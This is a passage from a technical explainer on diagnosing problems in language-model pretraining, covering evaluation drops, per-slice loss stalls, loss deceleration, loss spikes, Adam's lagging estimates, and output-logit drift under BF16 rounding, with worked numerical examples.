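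For that case, Snell and colleagues found a way to bring the jump within reach of smaller models. They fine-tuned weak models on the task, which means training them further on examples of it, and the score began to rise at a higher pretraining loss than it would have otherwise. The more examples they used, the earlier the rise came. They modelled the score as

score = B + A · max(T − L, 0)

where B is the score at chance, A is the slope of the rise and T is the loss at which it begins. T depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, m, through T(m) = k(log m)^r + c. By fitting the constants and then extrapolating m down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, they estimated where the rise would begin without fine-tuning.

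On MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, the estimates were within 0.1 nats of the actual point. In some cases the method worked with models trained on only a quarter of the compute needed to reach that point. But 0.1 nats can be a wide margin. With the invented constants from the previous section, quadrupling the compute of a 10-billion-parameter model lowers its loss by only 0.08 nats. The researchers also chose tasks on which they already knew larger models succeed, so they have not shown that the method can distinguish tasks that will soon become possible from those that won't.

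### Scores that fall as models grow

On some tasks larger models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. One example, which Wu and Lo take from earlier work, is NeQA, which adds a negation to ordinary multiple-choice questions. Weak models score near chance, while somewhat better ones score below chance because they ignore the negation and choose the answer to the original question. Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023 that such tasks contain a distractor, an easier task that models learn first. Once a model is good enough to handle the negation, its score rises, which makes the whole curve U-shaped.

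The same thing happens in ordinary benchmarks. One MMLU question asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, smaller models assigned a probability of 0.18 to the right answer, cold to hot without external energy. They assigned 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would fit if the word "doesn't" were missing from the question.

A healthy run can therefore have a falling score. If all the small models are on the falling part of the curve, the forecast for the large one will be too low, and its unexpectedly good score may look like a sign that test answers leaked into the training data. Individual answers help show whether a falling score comes from a distractor or from damage to the model. A model misled by a distractor should keep choosing the same tempting option, while a damaged model should make more varied mistakes.

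### A sudden drop with no loss spike

After pretraining, the *K2-Horizon* models went through mid-training, a shorter run on more carefully selected data with longer contexts. At 20,000 steps into the first stage, the 3.7-billion-parameter model's score fell by about 28 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by about 15 on GSM8K. The training loss did not spike at that point. By the next evaluated checkpoint, both scores were higher than before the drop. The 375-billion-parameter model had similar but milder drops on a reasoning benchmark and a programming benchmark in its fourth stage. The team reports no cause for any of these drops.

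Sampling error cannot plausibly explain drops this large, because the standard error of a score on a 1,000-question test is at most 1.6 points. The steady loss also makes it unlikely that the model had become much worse at predicting text in general. But the loss gives little information about whether the model ends its answers properly or puts them where the scoring program looks for them. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and the program cannot read 47% of its answers. If the unreadable answers are correct as often as the rest, the score drops 28 points to 32%, even though the model has lost no knowledge.

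Several checks would separate a fault in the model from one in the evaluation:

- Run the same evaluation again on the same checkpoint, preferably on another machine. If the score recovers, the first evaluation was faulty.
- Run the current evaluation code on an older checkpoint with a known score. If that score has fallen too, something in the code or its settings has changed. The K2-Horizon team used different evaluation protocols for pretraining and mid-training, and warn against reading a jump between the two as a gain.
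- Read the answers and count those that are empty, cut off or in the wrong format. If accuracy on the readable answers is normal, the model may have changed how it answers while knowing as much as before.
- Measure the loss on the correct answers directly, with no generated text. A normal value points to the generation or the scoring, and a high one points to the weights.
- Feed the same text to the model in the training software and in the software used for evaluation. Developers often convert a checkpoint between the two, and a large difference in the outputs suggests a faulty conversion.
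- Evaluate the checkpoints saved just before and after. A drop in one file alone suggests a damaged copy, while a gradual fall and recovery would mean that the model really did get worse for a while.

The last check needs to be done promptly, because the checkpoints it relies on may be deleted. The K2-Horizon team, for example, gradually deleted most of theirs and usually kept only one every 5,000 steps for evaluation.

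Some failures involve both the model and the evaluation. The K2-Horizon team mid-trained its model on coding exercises whose files were always in a directory called "workspace". When evaluations put the files elsewhere, the model still looked for that directory, and its pass rate fell by 40% on tasks that did not state the location. Changing the evaluation would have raised the score without correcting this behavior, so the team varied the directories in the training data from the fourth stage onward.

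### MiniMax's return to full attention

In the K2-Horizon case, the benchmark scores showed something the loss did not. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, had a problem that even its usual benchmark scores did not show, and it arose from a change to the attention layers. In full attention, every token can look back at every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. MiniMax's earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, used full attention in some layers and, in the others, a kind of attention whose computation grows only in proportion to the length.

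*Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, by Sun, the head of pretraining, explains why the company went back to full attention. Small hybrid models had matched full attention on the benchmarks of the time, including MMLU and MATH. At larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at complex multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several facts or steps. The team built proxy metrics for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but they did not know whether the match would hold in a still larger model. M2, which has 230 billion parameters, uses full attention in every layer.

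Neither Sun nor the technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), quantifies the multi-hop deficit. It may have appeared only in larger models, or the small hybrids may have had it too and the benchmarks in use did not test for it well. Alternatively, small models may be so poor at multi-hop problems that both designs scored near chance, hiding any difference between them. In that case, a better benchmark would not have helped at small scale, but a continuous measure of the right answer's probability might have.

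In a different experiment, MiniMax took a model with full attention and continued its pretraining with sliding-window attention in part of the network, which lets a token see only a limited stretch of recent text. The hybrid scored 85.6 on MMLU against 85.5 for full attention, and both scored 60.3 on MATH. On a test that asks for the most common words in a text, both scored 99 at 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens the hybrid scored 72 and full attention scored 90. This failure depends on context length, so tests on short texts would miss it at any number of parameters.

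Sun believes that early in pretraining, a model forms the attention patterns it uses to find information far back in a text, and that later training can hardly change them. If so, the result applies mainly to converting a finished model. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that another sliding-window hybrid matched or surpassed full attention once each attention head could learn to give little or no weight to any token. Sun denies that this kind of adjustment was what the MiniMax hybrid lacked, and the two results remain hard to reconcile.

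MiniMax soon moved away from full attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens, scores the blocks with a small added component and lets each token attend to only 16 of them, or at most 2,048 tokens. In a 109-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens, the method performed about as well as full attention on benchmarks, and the company used it in its next model, M3. The small hybrids had also matched full attention on benchmarks before their weakness appeared, but this comparison used a much larger model, so a new deficit is less likely to emerge between the test and the product.

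## Training loss that stalls on part of the data

The training loss is a weighted average of the losses on separate slices of the data:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_K·L_K

The average loss weights each slice by its share of the tokens. Suppose a slice with 1% of the tokens should reach a loss of 1.6 nats but stays at 2.0. The average is then 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 nats too high, which is no more than the seed noise in the earlier worked example. But within the slice, the model gives the right token only two thirds of the probability it should, on a geometric average.

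If the other 99% of the tokens improve by 0.050 nats in the meantime, the average still falls by 0.0495.

A change in the data mixture can change the average loss even when the loss on each slice stays the same. Suppose the loss is 0.9 on code and 2.4 on web text. Raising the share of code from 10% to 20% lowers the average from 2.25 to 2.10, although the model is no better at either. Developers therefore need a fixed set of held-out text for each slice, as they do for the overall loss.

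### Choosing the slices

The simplest way to define slices is by source, since developers usually know where each document came from. Paloma, the benchmark that Marin used for its forecast, is divided this way. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built it because most evaluations reported one perplexity (e raised to the average loss) for a single body of held-out text. They divided English text and code into 546 domains, including the 100 largest communities on Reddit and a range of programming languages, and found domains where the loss did not improve steadily as training continued. They report a perplexity of 391,171 on one set of arXiv papers, against 14 on an overlapping set of academic text. The first figure is equivalent to a loss of 12.9 nats per token, which is worse than the 10.8 from guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens. A model that can read academic prose is unlikely to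 be that bad at the content of the papers, so their format is a more likely cause. Paloma has since been used to monitor training, and Marin tracked a large part of it while training its 8-billion-parameter model.

The data can also be divided by language, but loss per token can be misleading there because a tokeniser splits some languages into more tokens than others. Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis* describes a tool that avoids this problem when comparing two models on the same slice by converting their losses to bits per byte of the original text. If one model splits a 100-byte sentence into 20 tokens at 2.0 nats each, and another splits it into 40 tokens at 1.0 nat each, both have a total loss of 40 nats, or 0.58 bits per byte. Comparing two languages is still difficult because some scripts need more bytes per character.

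Slices can also cut across documents. A fault in uncommon tokens can disappear into the average even within a single domain, and grouping tokens by frequency brings it out. (Entries that the model almost never saw cause separate trouble.)

Or a developer can let the losses define the groups. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, took TinyLlama, a finished model with 1.1 billion parameters, and trained it on another 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. After every billion tokens they measured the loss on each of about 320,000 held-out tokens. They fitted a straight line to each token's losses and sorted the tokens by the change along it:

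| Loss history | Rule | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | Fell by more than 0.2 nats | 26% |
| Rising | Rose by more than 0.2 nats | 12% |
| Steadily low | Changed less, and ended at or below the average | 51% |
| Steadily high | Changed less, and ended above the average | 11% |

The fall in the average loss came from about a quarter of the tokens, and the loss on one token in eight rose. The exact shares are uncertain because many losses fluctuated widely between checkpoints, and repeating the run would probably move many tokens across the 0.2-nat threshold. The tokens whose losses fluctuated most included gibberish, custom symbols, timetables and bibliographic references, but also ordinary conjunctions and punctuation.

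A token's loss can stay high whether or not the token is learnable. To estimate learnability, Lin and colleagues trained a reference model on a small, carefully chosen set of text and subtracted its loss on each token from that of the model in training. They call the difference excess loss. A high value suggests that the token can be learned, because the reference model has learned it. When they trained the 1.1-billion-parameter model only on the 60% of tokens with the highest excess loss, its average score on mathematical tasks was 16.5 points higher than after ordinary training. Much of that gain may come from steering the model towards text that resembles the tests, and the loss on the unselected tokens rose significantly. Excess loss can also be used purely for diagnosis, without changing the training run.

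### A forecast for every slice

Even in a healthy model, the loss on some slices flattens because it is close to its irreducible value. A slice has stalled if its loss stays flat where its own forecast keeps falling. Developers can make this forecast without new training by fitting a separate scaling law for each slice to the ladder's saved checkpoints, much as the K2-Horizon team did for several kinds of held-out text. In the opening example, the slice would show a residual of +0.4 nats, a hundred times its effect on the average loss.

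Measuring the loss on a slice precisely requires enough held-out text. If the losses of individual tokens have a standard deviation of 2.5 nats, which is realistic, the average over 10,000 independent tokens has a standard error of 0.025 nats. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the true error is larger. Scoring every checkpoint on the same text cancels much of this error when checkpoints are compared, but variation between training seeds remains and tends to be greater for a small slice than for the whole dataset.

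Testing many slices also produces false alarms. If a developer flags every slice whose loss is more than two standard deviations above its forecast, a healthy slice has a 2.3% chance of being flagged, so about 12 of Paloma's 546 domains would be flagged even if all were healthy. Repeating the test at every checkpoint adds more false alarms. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in one round at 5% requires raising the threshold to about 3.7 standard deviations, which means missing smaller stalls.

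A reasonable compromise is to use the lower threshold as a screen and score the flagged slices again on fresh documents. The second measurement also gives a better estimate of the gap, because noise will on average have raised the first measured loss of slices picked for their high residuals. Fresh documents don't correct for seed noise or a bad forecast. If dozens of slices have high residuals together, a problem with the forecast or the whole model is more likely than dozens of separate faults.

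### Gaps that close and gaps that widen

Even healthy slices improve at different speeds. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, measured this by dividing the loss on one slice by the loss on a baseline slice and fitting the ratio to the training compute F:

G(F) = γ·F^Δ

γ sets the initial gap and Δ the speed at which it changes. If Δ is negative the slice catches up with the baseline, and if it is positive the slice falls further behind. They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three corpora, with budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. These are small runs. The 32-billion K2-Horizon model used about 40,000 times the largest budget.

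Gaps between academic subjects narrowed as the budget grew. For models trained on openly licensed text, the loss on MMLU humanities questions was 29% higher than the loss on science and engineering questions at the smallest budget, and within 5% of it at the largest. For models trained on filtered web text, the gap shrank from 21% to 12%.

Regional varieties of English improved at different rates as compute increased. The researchers compared samples of written English from several countries with American English. Each tenfold increase in compute narrowed the gap for Canadian English by 0.3 to 0.5%, left the gap for Singapore almost unchanged, and widened it by 0.5 to 0.9% for Sri Lanka and 0.3 to 0.8% for Nigeria. Varieties with more English-speaking internet users when the samples were collected tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84. This fits the idea that a slice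 improves more slowly when the training data contains less of it, though the number of internet users is only a rough estimate of how much of each variety the data contains.

The loss fell for every variety, so none of these slices stalled. Some of the widening may be an effect of using a ratio. Suppose the baseline falls from 2.0 to 1.5 and the other slice from 2.2 to 1.7. Both improve by 0.5 and the difference stays at 0.2, but the ratio rises from 1.10 to 1.13. A slice with a higher irreducible loss will look increasingly disadvantaged by this measure even if the model learns everything learnable in it. Fitting the irreducible loss, E, for each slice would show how much of the widening it explains, but would require more runs.

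Held and colleagues got the most useful result for diagnosis by varying model size and the number of training tokens separately. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of tokens fixed shifted the gaps much as before. Training a 40-million-parameter model on more tokens improved performance on all the varieties together and hardly changed the gaps. A developer who only trains the same small model for longer could therefore miss a gap that opens in a larger one.

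The researchers interpreted a slope only if its sign was significant at the 5% level in a bootstrap test. This rule is sensible for one comparison, but applied to hundreds of slices it would again produce false alarms.

### Loss deceleration and opposed gradients

Training can slow down on some tokens because progress on others undoes it. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, studied this in an abrupt slowdown that they call loss deceleration. Plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, the loss curve of a language model looks like two straight lines, a steep one and then a much flatter one. After the bend, the loss at step T is approximately

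L(T) = L_d · (t_d / T)^(r_d)

where t_d is the step at which the bend occurs, L_d the loss at that point and r_d the steepness of the second line.

The team trained models of 14, 37, 78, 144, 285 and 472 million parameters, each for about 262,000 steps of half a million tokens. They also fitted the published loss curves of two larger models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. The last column below follows from r_d.

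| Model | Loss at the bend (L_d) | r_d | Final loss | Fall in loss from doubling the steps after the bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 4.05 | 0.013 | 3.88 | 0.9% |
| 78M | 3.38 | 0.020 | 3.15 | 1.4% |
| 472M | 3.16 | 0.035 | 2.80 | 2.4% |
| OLMo-1B | 2.86 | 0.034 | 2.40 | 2.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.64 | 0.053 | 2.03 | 3.6% |

Before the bend, doubling the steps lowered the 14-million-parameter model's loss by about 11%. Larger models reach a lower loss before their improvement slows, and it then slows less. The OLMo models also used larger batches and longer sequences, which explains part of their advantage. The plateau is therefore less severe in larger models. If the loss on a slice of the data stalls in the large run but not in the small ones, loss deceleration alone is a poor explanation.

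The bend came at roughly 4,000 to 6,000 steps in every model. In a separate test, quadrupling the batch size hardly changed the step where it occurred. A 100-million-parameter ladder run with 20 tokens per parameter trains on 2 billion tokens. That is only 4,000 steps at this batch size, so the run could end before the bend. Fitting such runs together with longer ones might make the forecast too optimistic.

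To explain the slowdown, the researchers measured how much the changes on individual tokens cancel. Let Δℓ_i be the change in loss on token i between two checkpoints. The destructive interference is

D = 1 − |ΣΔℓ_i| / Σ|Δℓ_i|

D is 0 if every token improves and 1 if the gains and losses cancel exactly. Suppose the losses on four tokens change by −0.5, −0.3, +0.4 and +0.3 nats. The sum is −0.1 and the total movement is 1.5, so D is 0.93. The loss on each token moved by 0.375 nats on average, but the average loss fell by only 0.025 nats.

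The fall in the average loss equals M(1 − D), where M is the average size of the change per token and D is the fraction of that change that cancels across tokens. Progress can therefore slow because the changes get smaller or because more of them cancel. Mircea and colleagues compared checkpoints at steps t and 2t and found that M fell from 0.75 to 0.5 during deceleration, while D rose from 0.5 to 0.95. The smaller changes reduced progress by a factor of 1.5, and the increased cancellation reduced it by a factor of 10. They call this state zero-sum learning.

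They then looked for the same cancellation in the gradients. For each parameter, they replaced Δℓ_i in the formula with the gradient of token i's loss, then averaged D over the parameters. Opposition was already high at the start of training and approached its maximum at the time of the bend. Computing a gradient for every token takes a lot of compute, so they used an approximation for most of this work. They checked it against true per-token gradients in models of up to 144 million parameters. The true gradients behaved the same way and were even more strongly opposed.

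For a small update Δθ, a token's loss changes by approximately the dot product of Δθ with that token's gradient, so opposed gradients produce opposed changes in loss. After the bend, the correlation between these predicted changes and the real ones was close to 1. The loss surface was also flatter after the bend, which counts against the explanation that updates were overshooting because the surface had become too sharply curved.

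Larger models reduce the slowdown in two ways. Most of their advantage at the bend is already present by step 32, when their gradients are larger and the loss falls faster. After the bend, their tokens interfere less with one another. This is surprising because gradients in larger models are more opposed on average, but these models also have more parameters on which opposition is low. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more directions in which many tokens can improve together. That is plausible, but the evidence is a pattern across model sizes, and no experiment changed the opposition directly.

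Strongly opposed gradients show that progress has become difficult, but they can come from irreducible uncertainty as well as from a conflict that a better model could resolve. Suppose a context is followed by "heads" half the time and "tails" the other half. The best possible model gives each a probability of one half. Any small change that helps the "heads" examples then hurts the "tails" examples equally, so D for the gradients is 1 even though the model has nothing left to learn. More generally, gradients must cancel at any minimum of the loss. The curve fits assume an irreducible loss of zero, but some of the flattening may just be the loss approaching a floor above zero.

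### The Marin 8B case

A held-out loss can rise even though the model has improved. During the first phase of its 8-billion-parameter run, Marin trained in cycles, keeping the learning rate high for most of each cycle and then lowering it briefly so the loss could settle. At step 200,000, the team doubled the cycle length, from a 1,000-step decay every 10,000 steps to a 2,000-step decay every 20,000.

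The longer decay lowered the training loss and the loss on several Paloma domains, including a general web corpus and Wikipedia. But the loss rose markedly on others, including the 100 Reddit communities, tweets in African American English, and posts from 4chan and the "manosphere", a group of online forums about men. All of this is informal online writing, so a developer could easily have concluded that the model was getting worse at informal English and added more of it to the training data.

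The real cause was that every text in the affected domains ended with a space, which the team had not removed, whereas the training documents did not. The deeper decay let the model learn more precisely what its training documents looked like, so it gave the final space a lower probability. Afterwards, the loss on most of the affected domains began to fall again.

One token can have this effect if the texts are short. Suppose the loss on the final space rises from 4 nats to 9. The average loss then rises by 0.2 nats in a 25-token tweet, but by only 0.005 in a 1,000-token article. Marin does not report the loss for each token, but a list of the positions where it had changed most would have shown that the problem was at the ends of the texts. Rescoring the checkpoints from before and after step 200,000 with the spaces removed would then confirm the cause without any training.

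The same run contains a similar unexplained result. When the team changed to a mixture with more high-quality data for the first long decay, the loss on the general web corpus rose sharply, although the finished model did well on benchmarks. In a later decay with a different web dataset, the loss on that corpus fell. The team suspects differences in formatting but did not investigate. Formatting can affect these measurements. In Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, keeping some of a web page's formatting when converting it to plain text improved the loss on Paloma.

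### Finding the cause of a stall

A residual loss of 0.4 nats on a slice could mean that the loss is slightly too high on nearly every token, or that it is 10 nats too high on 4% of the tokens and fine on the rest. Sorting the slice's tokens by loss and reading the worst ones in context is a useful step before any experiment. A few tests can then distinguish between four common causes.

| Test | Irreducible uncertainty | Too little capacity | Conflict with other data | Corrupted or wrongly tokenised text |
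|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the held-out text and score the same checkpoint again | No change | No change | No change | Loss drops at once |
| Score the slice with a much stronger model | Still high | Much lower | Lower | Often still high until the text is corrected |
| Compare ladder models of different sizes trained on the same tokens | Flat at every size | Falls steadily with size | Falls with size, but less predictably | Little or no fall |
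| Retrain a small model with one other slice removed | No change | Slight gain, whichever slice goes | Clear gain for one particular slice | No change |
| Train the checkpoint further on the slice alone and score unseen text from it | No lasting fall | Falls, while most other slices get worse | Falls, while one or two others get much worse | Falls as the model learns the faulty format |

The first test works when the fault is only in the held-out text, as it was at Marin. If the training text is faulty, correcting the held-out copy may leave the loss high or even raise it. In that case the developer should decode the stored tokens and compare the result with the original documents. Counting tokens per byte is another quick check. If a slice of ordinary German needs twice as many tokens per byte as other German text, the tokeniser has probably received damaged characters or text in the wrong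 encoding.

Comparison with a stronger model can show that a stalled loss is not due to irreducible uncertainty, but it can't prove that it is. If any model reaches a loss of 1.6 nats on the slice without having seen it in training, 2.0 is not the lowest achievable loss. If no available model does better than 2.0, the text might be unpredictable, or all the models might share the same weakness. The comparison is misleading if the stronger model has memorised the text, so recent documents are the safest choice. The losses need to be compared in bits per byte because the two models will often have different tokenisers.

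When removing other slices, the developer should keep the number of tokens from the stalled slice the same. Otherwise its share of the data rises, and its loss may fall just because the model trains on more of it. A slice may be behind because it is rare, in which case training on more of it lowers its loss and leaves the losses on other slices almost unchanged. The remedy is then more data from that slice, and a larger model or a different mixture of the other sources would not be the obvious choice.

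The developer can also look for conflict in saved checkpoints by scoring two of them on the same held-out tokens and computing the change in loss on each slice. If the stalled slice gets worse only in the intervals when one other slice improves, the two may be competing. This method needs no gradients and little compute, but a shared cause, such as a change in the learning rate, can produce the same pattern, so the removal test is still necessary.

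Capacity and conflict are the hardest pair to tell apart, and they may not be fully distinct. In the experiments by Mircea and colleagues, tokens interfered less with one another in larger models, so adding parameters also relieves conflict. Removing equal-sized slices of the training data can still help in choosing a fix. If removing any slice helps about equally, the model lacks capacity and a larger one should help. If removing one particular slice helps far more than removing the others, changing the data may be cheaper than enlarging the model.

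## Loss spikes and late divergence

A loss spike shows up in the average loss within a few steps, whereas a stall on one slice of the data can stay hidden there for weeks. Most spikes fade without intervention. Late divergence begins more gently but does not recover, so it can waste far more training. Either pattern can have several unrelated causes, and the loss curve alone rarely shows which one is responsible.

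### Measuring a spike

The loss varies from batch to batch even in a healthy run, so a detector has to compare each rise with the usual variation. The *K2-Horizon* team used a robust z-score:

z_t = (y_t − m_t) / (1.4826 × MAD_t)

Here y_t is the loss at step t, and m_t is the median loss over a trailing window covering 1% of the run, or 11,000 steps in a run of 1.1 million. MAD_t, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between the losses in that window and m_t. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the noise is normally distributed. A spike episode starts when z exceeds 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row.

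Suppose the last nine losses were 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91, 0.89, 0.90, 0.92, 0.88 and 0.90. (A real window is far longer, and its median moves as the loss falls.) The median is 0.90 and the median distance from it is 0.01, so the denominator is 0.0148. A new loss of 0.96 gives z = 4.0, which is too low to start an episode, but a loss of 1.00 gives z = 6.7 and starts one.

Medians also keep an old spike from hiding a new one. If the third loss in the list had been 5.40, the mean would have risen from 0.90 to 1.40, and a loss of 1.00 would have looked low. The median and the MAD would not have changed.

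If the noise were normally distributed, a run of 1.1 million steps would produce only about 0.3 false flags. Real batches produce extreme values more often than that, so some episodes that barely pass the threshold of 5 may just be batches of unusually hard text.

A count of episodes also doesn't measure their severity. In one episode of the 375-billion-parameter run, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step (z of about 15) and training continued unaffected. In another, it climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. Half the episodes in the first phase of that run lasted four steps or fewer. The median episode peaked at a z of about 17 and the largest at about 950.

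The team used a cruder monitor to decide when to intervene. Every 30 minutes it checked the recent losses and rolled the run back if ten consecutive steps all exceeded 0.97 and at least one exceeded 1.2. The ten-step requirement kept brief spikes from triggering a rollback. But fixed thresholds need retuning whenever the normal loss changes. In the second phase, which used a new data mixture, the loss was about 1.0, so a healthy run would have exceeded 0.97 for ten consecutive steps much of the time.

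### Attention logits

In their experiments, Wortsman and colleagues linked large attention logits to divergence. These logits harm training through the softmax, the function that turns logits into attention weights. Each logit is the dot product of a query and a key, divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. If training doubles every entry in both vectors, the logit quadruples.

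If two positions have logits of 1 and 0, they get 73% and 27% of the attention. Multiplying both logits by ten gives the first position 99.995%. The gradient that shifts attention between them is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the first position's weight. This factor falls from 0.20 to 0.00005, so if the attention head is attending to the wrong position, training can barely correct it.

Very large logits also make attention sensitive to small changes. At a logit of 10,000, a change of 0.1% is 10 units, enough to move nearly all the attention weight from one position to another. A small update to the model's parameters can then change the layer's output completely.

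QK-norm prevents this by dividing each query and key by its root mean square before taking the dot product. Both vectors then have length √d, so the logit cannot exceed √d, or 11.3 for 128-dimensional vectors. Many implementations multiply the normalised vectors by learned gains, which can raise this limit, but the logits can no longer grow just because the query and key weights do.

QK-norm also helps with diagnosis. Chen and colleagues used it in every experiment in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* so that any instability they saw would have a cause other than attention-logit growth.

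### When Adam's estimate lags

AdamW divides each parameter's update by √v, where v is its running average of squared gradients:

v_t = β₂·v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂)·g_t²

Adam divides each update by the square root of v, a running average of squared gradients, and β₂ sets how quickly the weight on old gradients decays. That weight halves in 693 steps at β₂ = 0.999 and in about 14 steps at 0.95. When gradients suddenly grow, v lags behind and the updates become too large. Suppose a gradient has long had a size of 0.01 and then jumps to 0.1 and stays there. Ignoring momentum, the tenth update after the jump is still 7.1 times its normal size with β₂ = 0.999, but only 1.6 times with 0.95.

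Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* that this lag can cause a spike without an unusual batch or any change in the shape of the loss. They used Adam to minimise L = θ²/2, a simple bowl. Without momentum, each step multiplies θ by 1 − η/√v, where η is the learning rate. As θ nears the bottom, its gradient shrinks, v shrinks with it, and η/√v grows. Once this ratio exceeds 2, every step overshoots the bottom and leaves θ farther from it than before. Momentum of 0.9 raises the limit to 38, and the spikes began at nearly this value for every learning rate they tried.

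In one run with β₂ = 0.99, the ratio crossed the limit at step 782 and the gradient began to grow. But v kept shrinking until step 845, because the old average still outweighed the new gradients. Over those 63 steps the effective step size rose by another 37%, when it should have been falling. Then v caught up and the loss recovered. With β₂ = 0.5 and less momentum, v followed the gradient closely, and the loss only oscillated.

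The curvature of a neural network's loss varies by direction. Bai and colleagues found that exceeding a limit in the direction of greatest curvature was not enough to cause a spike. The loss rose when the curvature along the gradient passed that limit. In a transformer with about 10 million parameters, this indicator matched all seven spikes when they required it to stay high for three consecutive steps. One of those steps comes after the step being tested, so this version is better at explaining spikes than forecasting them. The calculation also takes a lot of compute for models much larger than 200 million parameters.

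They then trained a 187-million-parameter language model on 100 billion tokens. It had several spikes with β₂ = 0.999 and fewer with lower values, which is good evidence that the lag matters outside toy problems. But the lag can't explain every spike, because every *K2-Horizon* model used β₂ = 0.95 and the family still had hundreds of them.

### Output logits that drift

The last layer of a language model, known as the LM head, holds one row of weights e_i for each vocabulary entry. The output logit for entry i is z_i = e_i·h, where h is the model's final internal vector at that position. If y is the token that came next, the loss is

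log Z − z_y, with Z = Σ exp(z_i)

Google's PaLM engineers saw these logits drift far from zero and linked the drift to instability. They added a penalty called z-loss, λ(log Z)², typically with λ = 0.0001. When log Z is 10, the penalty is only 0.01 nats. At 1,000 it would be 100 nats, so the penalty strongly pushes the logits back long before then. Google's Gemma 2 instead passes the logits through a scaled tanh function, which caps them directly.

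Drift that adds the same number c to every logit raises both log Z and z_y by c, so the loss and all the probabilities stay the same. Chen and colleagues set out to explain how such drift could still end a training run.

The drift comes from Adam, as Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk argued in 2025. The gradient for row i is (p_i − y_i)h, where p_i is the predicted probability and y_i is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. The probabilities and the labels each sum to 1, so the gradients across all rows sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average row unchanged.

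Adam rescales each gradient by its own recent size, so gradients that sum to zero across the vocabulary can produce updates that do not. Suppose the vocabulary has three entries, and the gradients for one column of weights are −0.6, +0.5 and +0.1, which sum to zero. If the typical sizes of these gradients are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.05, Adam turns them into −1, +1 and +2, which sum to +2. The average row therefore moves, and this movement can accumulate over many steps. Typical gradient sizes vary strongly between common and rare tokens, so this imbalance can easily arise in a real vocabulary.

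In exact arithmetic the model would not be affected. Let μ be the average row. Subtracting μ from every row shifts every logit by the same amount, μ·h, and leaves the probabilities alone. The gradient that flows back into the rest of the network is Σ(p_i − y_i)e_i. The part due to μ is μ multiplied by Σ(p_i − y_i), which is zero. (Weight decay is an exception, because it acts on the size of the rows directly.)

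### How rounding makes the drift harmful

BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, stores numbers with only eight significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. The gap is about 0.008 between 1 and 2, and 8 between 1,024 and 2,048.

Chen and colleagues give an example with two logits, 0 and 1, which correspond to probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. Subtracting 1,025 from both leaves the exact probabilities unchanged, but BF16 rounds −1,025 and −1,024 to the same number, so both probabilities become 0.5. If the second token was correct, the loss rises from 0.31 to 0.69 nats. Most software subtracts the largest logit before computing the probabilities, but by then rounding has erased the difference.

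The harm from rounding therefore depends on the ratio of the average logit's size to the spread of the logits around it. If the average is −10 and the spread is 3, neighbouring representable numbers near the average are 0.06 apart and rounding does little harm. If the average is −1,000 with the same spread, they are 4 apart, which is wider than the spread. In their runs, the rounding error relative to the spread did grow with this ratio.

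To test whether rounding caused the failures, they trained 28-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens with three versions of the LM head. The first kept everything in 32 bits. The second, BF16 mixed, stored the weights in 32 bits but computed in 16, which is standard practice. The third, BF16 true, also stored the head's weights and optimiser state in 16 bits. The rest of the network used BF16 mixed throughout. They counted a run as failed if three consecutive evaluation losses after its midpoint were at least 0.01 nats above its lowest loss so far.

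| Peak learning rate | 32-bit head | BF16 mixed | BF16 true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | not tested | not tested | 0 of 5 failed |
| 0.003 | not tested | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.01 | not tested | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.03 | not tested | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.1 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The comparison at 0.1 is the most convincing. All ten 16-bit runs failed, but none of the runs with the 32-bit head did, even though their logits also grew. Large logits were therefore not enough to cause the divergence. If precision made no difference, the chance of such a clean split in this direction between the 32-bit and BF16 mixed runs would be about 1 in 250.

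At regular intervals, the researchers also recomputed the logits in 32 bits from the same internal vectors and compared them with the 16-bit logits. The difference grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. It appeared first in the BF16 true runs, which also failed first. Shorter training schedules of 4, 8 and 12 billion tokens showed progressively less of the late deterioration.

### Larger runs and possible remedies

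The same pattern appeared in models of 404 million parameters trained on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the compute-optimal budget. Two runs with different learning rates followed nearly the same loss curve for most of training. Then the one with the higher rate stopped improving, and its loss rose until the end. Chen and colleagues used these models to compare three remedies:

- z-loss, which penalises the drift.
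- μ-centering, which subtracts the average row from every row after each step.
- Training the LM head with SGD with momentum, which uses no separate rescaling for each weight and so leaves the average row alone. The rest of the network keeps AdamW.

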